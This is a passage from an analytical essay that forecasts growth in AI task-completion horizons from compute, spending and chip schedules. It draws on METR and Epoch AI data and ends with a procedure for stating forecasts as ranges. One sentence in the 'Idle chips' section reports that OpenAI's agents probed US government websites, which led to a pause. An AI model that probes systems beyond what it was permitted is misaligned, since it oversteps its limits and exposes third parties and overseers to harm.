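The same numbers give another estimate for the developer that replaces its 100,000 H100s. If its methods don't change, 2.5 times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.5^0.454, or 1.5, which is less than the 1.8 to 2.2 estimated earlier from ECI points. Once the extra experiments have had their full effect on methods, the factor is 2.5^0.89, or about 2.25.

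### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, then among models that a developer trained with the same methods, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for every family of models.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted one slope to all the data, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels.

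The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same text, so the largest had the least text per parameter and used its compute less efficiently. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. R² rose to 0.949 when they used this estimate in place of actual compute.

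A curve that flattens at the top fits better still, with an R² of 0.972. If that curve is right, γ falls as compute grows, and a slowdown in compute delays progress more. The forecast delay to a one-week horizon would be seven years instead of two. Data from two model families aren't enough to determine which shape is right, and the models in both are far smaller than today's leading models.

The same data imply that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. The central estimate is close to the threefold rate assumed for the swap.

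### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plan

In 2025, Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate. Compute would then grow at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly after that.

On the old seven-month doubling trend, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models succeed less often at longer tasks, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon and more of its growth still has to happen after 2028.

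The number of human researchers at OpenAI has grown 1.6-fold a year. When the equation includes them, halving only the growth of compute lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Three hardware schedules

To use the rule for another schedule, scale the doubling time by the ratio of the growth rates:

> new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old yearly growth of compute) ÷ ln(new yearly growth of compute)

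Research compute is rarely public, so the growth of frontier training compute, about 5-fold a year, has to stand in for it. The cost of training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Starting from a doubling time of four months:

- If chips stop improving, compute grows 3.5-fold a year, and the doubling time is 4 × 1.61 ÷ 1.25 = 5.1 months.
- If spending stays flat, compute grows 1.49-fold a year, and the doubling time is 4 × 1.61 ÷ 0.40 = 16 months.

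| Schedule | Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time | Yearly growth of horizon | Time for a tenfold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 5-fold | 4 months | 8-fold | 13 months |
| Chips stop improving | 3.5-fold | 5.1 months | 5-fold | 17 months |
| Spending stays flat | 1.49-fold | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

A freeze in chip technology would slow AI progress much less than a freeze in budgets, because higher spending accounts for most of the growth in compute.

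The 5-fold stand-in looks reasonable. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's total compute spending grows 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold. Multiplied by 1.49, these become 4.5-fold and 6-fold. (Both totals include the cost of serving customers, whose share may be changing.)

The 16-month figure applies to a developer that rents its chips, and so gets only as much compute as this year's budget buys. A developer that owns its chips would slow down more gradually, since its old chips keep running. If last year's purchases make up 60% of its fleet, spending the same amount again adds 89% to its capacity in the first year and 70% in the second. At 89%, the doubling time is about ten months.

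### Why horizons have outrun the rule

In January, METR (2026) published new horizon estimates based on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The four-month doubling time used above is close to the 131-day estimate.

Under strict proportionality, steady compute growth can't produce such a change. If 5-fold annual growth in compute goes with a doubling time of 196 days, a doubling time of 131 days would need 11-fold annual growth and one of 89 days would need 35-fold, but training compute kept growing about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that growth in horizons accelerated by less, 40% from October 2024, but even that would need compute to grow more than 9-fold a year.

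Reasoning training is the most obvious cause. Developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale in 2024, starting from a very small share of their training compute. If total training compute grows 5-fold in a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 50-fold. If the share rises to 50% the following year, it grows another 25-fold, but after that its yearly growth can't stay far above 5-fold for long.

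For this reason, the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow during 2026 and return to the seven-month trend in 2027. But in June 2026, the best ECI score was still on its trend line. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) described progress as fast and increasingly hard to measure. A slowdown may still come, but the essay's date for it was probably too early.

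Part of the acceleration comes from how METR measures horizons. Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. It cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31, and it had measured human times for just five of them. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from under three hours to over 12 hours. In March, METR (2026) made a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, but over two years of such fast growth, this lengthens the doubling time by only a few days.

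The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

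The leading models crossed that easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 80 days. Over the next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 113 days. Each figure depends on only two models, but the easy stretch may explain some of the 89-day pace. It can't explain all of it, since doubling every 113 days is still much faster than doubling every 196 days.

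Apart from the doubts about its statistics, the benchmark may not reflect how well models do real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and that the human times are for skilled people who are new to the project. A model with a one-month horizon could therefore not necessarily do a month of an experienced employee's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to OpenAI's own research tasks, on which the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations from METR's chart. Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's real work in November, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee.

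### Whether compute alone drives research

Horizons could also grow faster than the rule predicts because AI systems now do some of the research, which the equation without labour doesn't account for. A team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI.

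The size of the acceleration is much less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caution that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The case for acceleration also depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders can't examine the evidence from the unreleased models, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

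The finding about training compute doesn't refute the rule, which concerns research compute as a whole. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments too. Tadepalli uses a model in which

> pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

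Doubling both inputs doubles the pace of improvement, and compute accounts for 45% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. With this correction, Tadepalli estimates that the share due to AI is less than half.

The two accounts imply different forecasts if hardware growth slows. On Tadepalli's account, the acceleration would fade along with the growth in research compute. If METR's 80% is right, more of the acceleration would continue. The rule would be useless if AI labour could sustain progress without new chips. Current evidence doesn't show which account is right.

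### Updating the forecast for OpenAI's 2026 spending

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from $6.8 billion on research and inference together in 2024. Its spending would grow about 2.7-fold a year, and its compute about 4-fold, because chips also provide more compute per dollar over time. At that rate, the rule gives a doubling time of 4.6 months, so OpenAI's 2026 budget keeps it fairly close to the trend.

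The forecast of 2033 for a one-month horizon now looks too late, mainly because horizons have been doubling faster than every seven months. In May 2026, along with its result for Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so 16 hours is a usable starting point for that month. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times as long. If horizons double every four months, the leading models would reach 160 hours around June 2027. Even if doubling takes seven months, they would get there around April 2028, before a slowdown that starts in 2028 could delay them much.

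Later milestones still depend on how long spending can keep growing. In an essay on the leading developers' revenue, Epoch AI describes how annual growth might fall from 3-fold to 2-fold, then to 50% and to 20–30%, as they approach the size of the world's largest companies. If spending on compute follows revenue and chips improve as before, the doubling time lengthens like this:

| Yearly growth of compute spending | Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time |
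|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 4.3 months |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 5.9 months |
| 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 8 months |
| 1.25-fold | 1.9-fold | 10 months |

If spending grows 3-fold a year until the end of 2027, 2-fold in 2028, 1.5-fold in 2029 and 1.25-fold a year after that, the leading models would reach a one-year horizon (about 2,000 hours) around March 2029. Without the slowdown, they would reach it in September 2028, only half a year earlier.

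The delay is much longer if the underlying pace is slower, because more of the growth then falls in the years when budgets hardly rise. With a doubling time of seven months at today's compute growth, the same spending path delays the one-year horizon from mid-2030 to mid-2033. An error in the starting pace can therefore affect the forecast more than the spending plan does.

### Whether capability jumps with each chip generation

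Performance per dollar improves in spurts, as buyers switch to each new generation of chips. If capability followed the same pattern, the best models' scores should rise in similar steps.

New hardware has not produced a visible jump in frontier capability. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, and all 13 models are within about two points of it. The switch from H100s to GB300s is worth 4 to 5 points, so a jump of that size should have been visible.

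OpenAI's first models trained on Blackwell chips provide a more direct test. GPT-5.2 Pro, from a family that OpenAI trained partly on Blackwell, scored 0.1 points above the line in December 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex, reportedly trained only on Blackwell, scored 0.9 points below it two months later. The frontier rose at about 15 points a year both in the 11 months before GPT-5's release in August 2025 and in the ten months after.

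The clearest change of pace came with reasoning models. Before them, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, before Nvidia had sold Blackwell in volume, so the change came from a new way of training models on existing chips.

One reason for the smooth line is that the world's stock of compute grew smoothly too. Epoch AI's quarterly figures on spending and performance per dollar make it possible to add up all the chips sold since the start of 2023:

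| Quarter | Performance per dollar of chips bought (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Growth of total compute sold | Best ECI at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 47% | 130.0 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 41% | 136.6 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 43% | 142.7 |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 41% | 144.6 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 36% | 147.5 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 37% | 150.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33 | 32% | 155.1 |

Performance per dollar more than doubled between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025. Yet total computing power grew by 41% in the quarter before Blackwell arrived, 43% in the quarter it arrived and 41% in the next. Buyers switched to the new chips over several quarters and kept the old ones, so the average performance per dollar of all chips bought since 2023 rose only about 1.7-fold. Higher spending accounted for most of the growth. These figures are for chips sold, rated at peak speed. The chips enter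 service over the following months, which spreads the effect further.

Developers also smooth the pace of improvement. They combine chip generations in one training run, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2, and release their models at different times, so the record passes from one company to another. Software improves while the hardware stays the same. Nvidia's 27% gain on DeepSeek-V3 in three months needed no new chips and came when no new generation was due.

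A single developer can still see a jump. If the developer with 100,000 H100s replaces them all at once and changes nothing else, its next model should improve by the full 4 to 5 points. For the frontier as a whole, the steady trend predicts improvement better than chip launch dates do.

### Idle chips

The rule assumes that developers use the hardware they have, but they may choose not to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning that summer, while the company strengthened its safety controls. The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

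A pause in training delays models without reducing the number of chips, so a forecaster should add the pause to the release date and keep the growth rate of compute the same. If the horizon otherwise doubles every four months, stopping all training for two weeks would make it about 8% shorter on any later date, and stopping for six months would make it about 65% shorter. The real loss may be smaller, because the developer can use the chips for experiments or customers during the pause and may have a larger cluster when training resumes.

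### Stating a forecast as a range

Several inputs are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a single date or number would be misleading. The following procedure gives a range, using the best model's 50% horizon at the end of 2027 as an example.

1. **Fix what the forecast is about.** Name the measure, the reliability level, the date, and whether the forecast concerns one developer or the frontier. An 80% horizon needs its own starting value.
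2. **Choose a starting value that someone has measured.** Here it is 16 hours in May 2026, 20 months before the target date. If the true value was twice as high, every result doubles.
3. **Take a low, a middle and a high doubling time.** METR's data support three months (the pace since 2024), four months (roughly the pace since 2023) and seven months (the pace since 2019).
4. **Write down the hardware schedules.** Multiply the growth of spending by the growth of performance per dollar, and convert each result into a doubling time with the rule.
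5. **Calculate every combination.** The horizon is the starting value × 2^(months ÷ doubling time):

| Doubling time at current compute growth | Current trends continue | Chips stop improving | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,600 hours | 580 hours | 50 hours |
| 4 months | 510 hours | 240 hours | 38 hours |
| 7 months | 120 hours | 75 hours | 26 hours |

6. **Remove combinations that come too late to matter.** New chips take about 14 months to produce a new model even at a ready site. Models released by the end of 2027 will mostly run their training on chips that developers already have or have ordered, so a change of schedule now would hardly affect them. That leaves the column for current trends, with a range of 120 to 1,600 hours (three weeks to ten months of work) and a middle value of about 510. For 2029, all three columns would count.
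7. **Allow for pauses.** Subtract any months in which the developer is likely to stop training. A three-month stop lowers the middle value from 510 to about 300 hours.
8. **Say what would change the forecast.** Epoch AI's trend line puts the next ECI record at about 170 if it comes on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. If new records in early 2027 fall below that interval, the seven-month row deserves more weight. If they land above it, the three-month row does.
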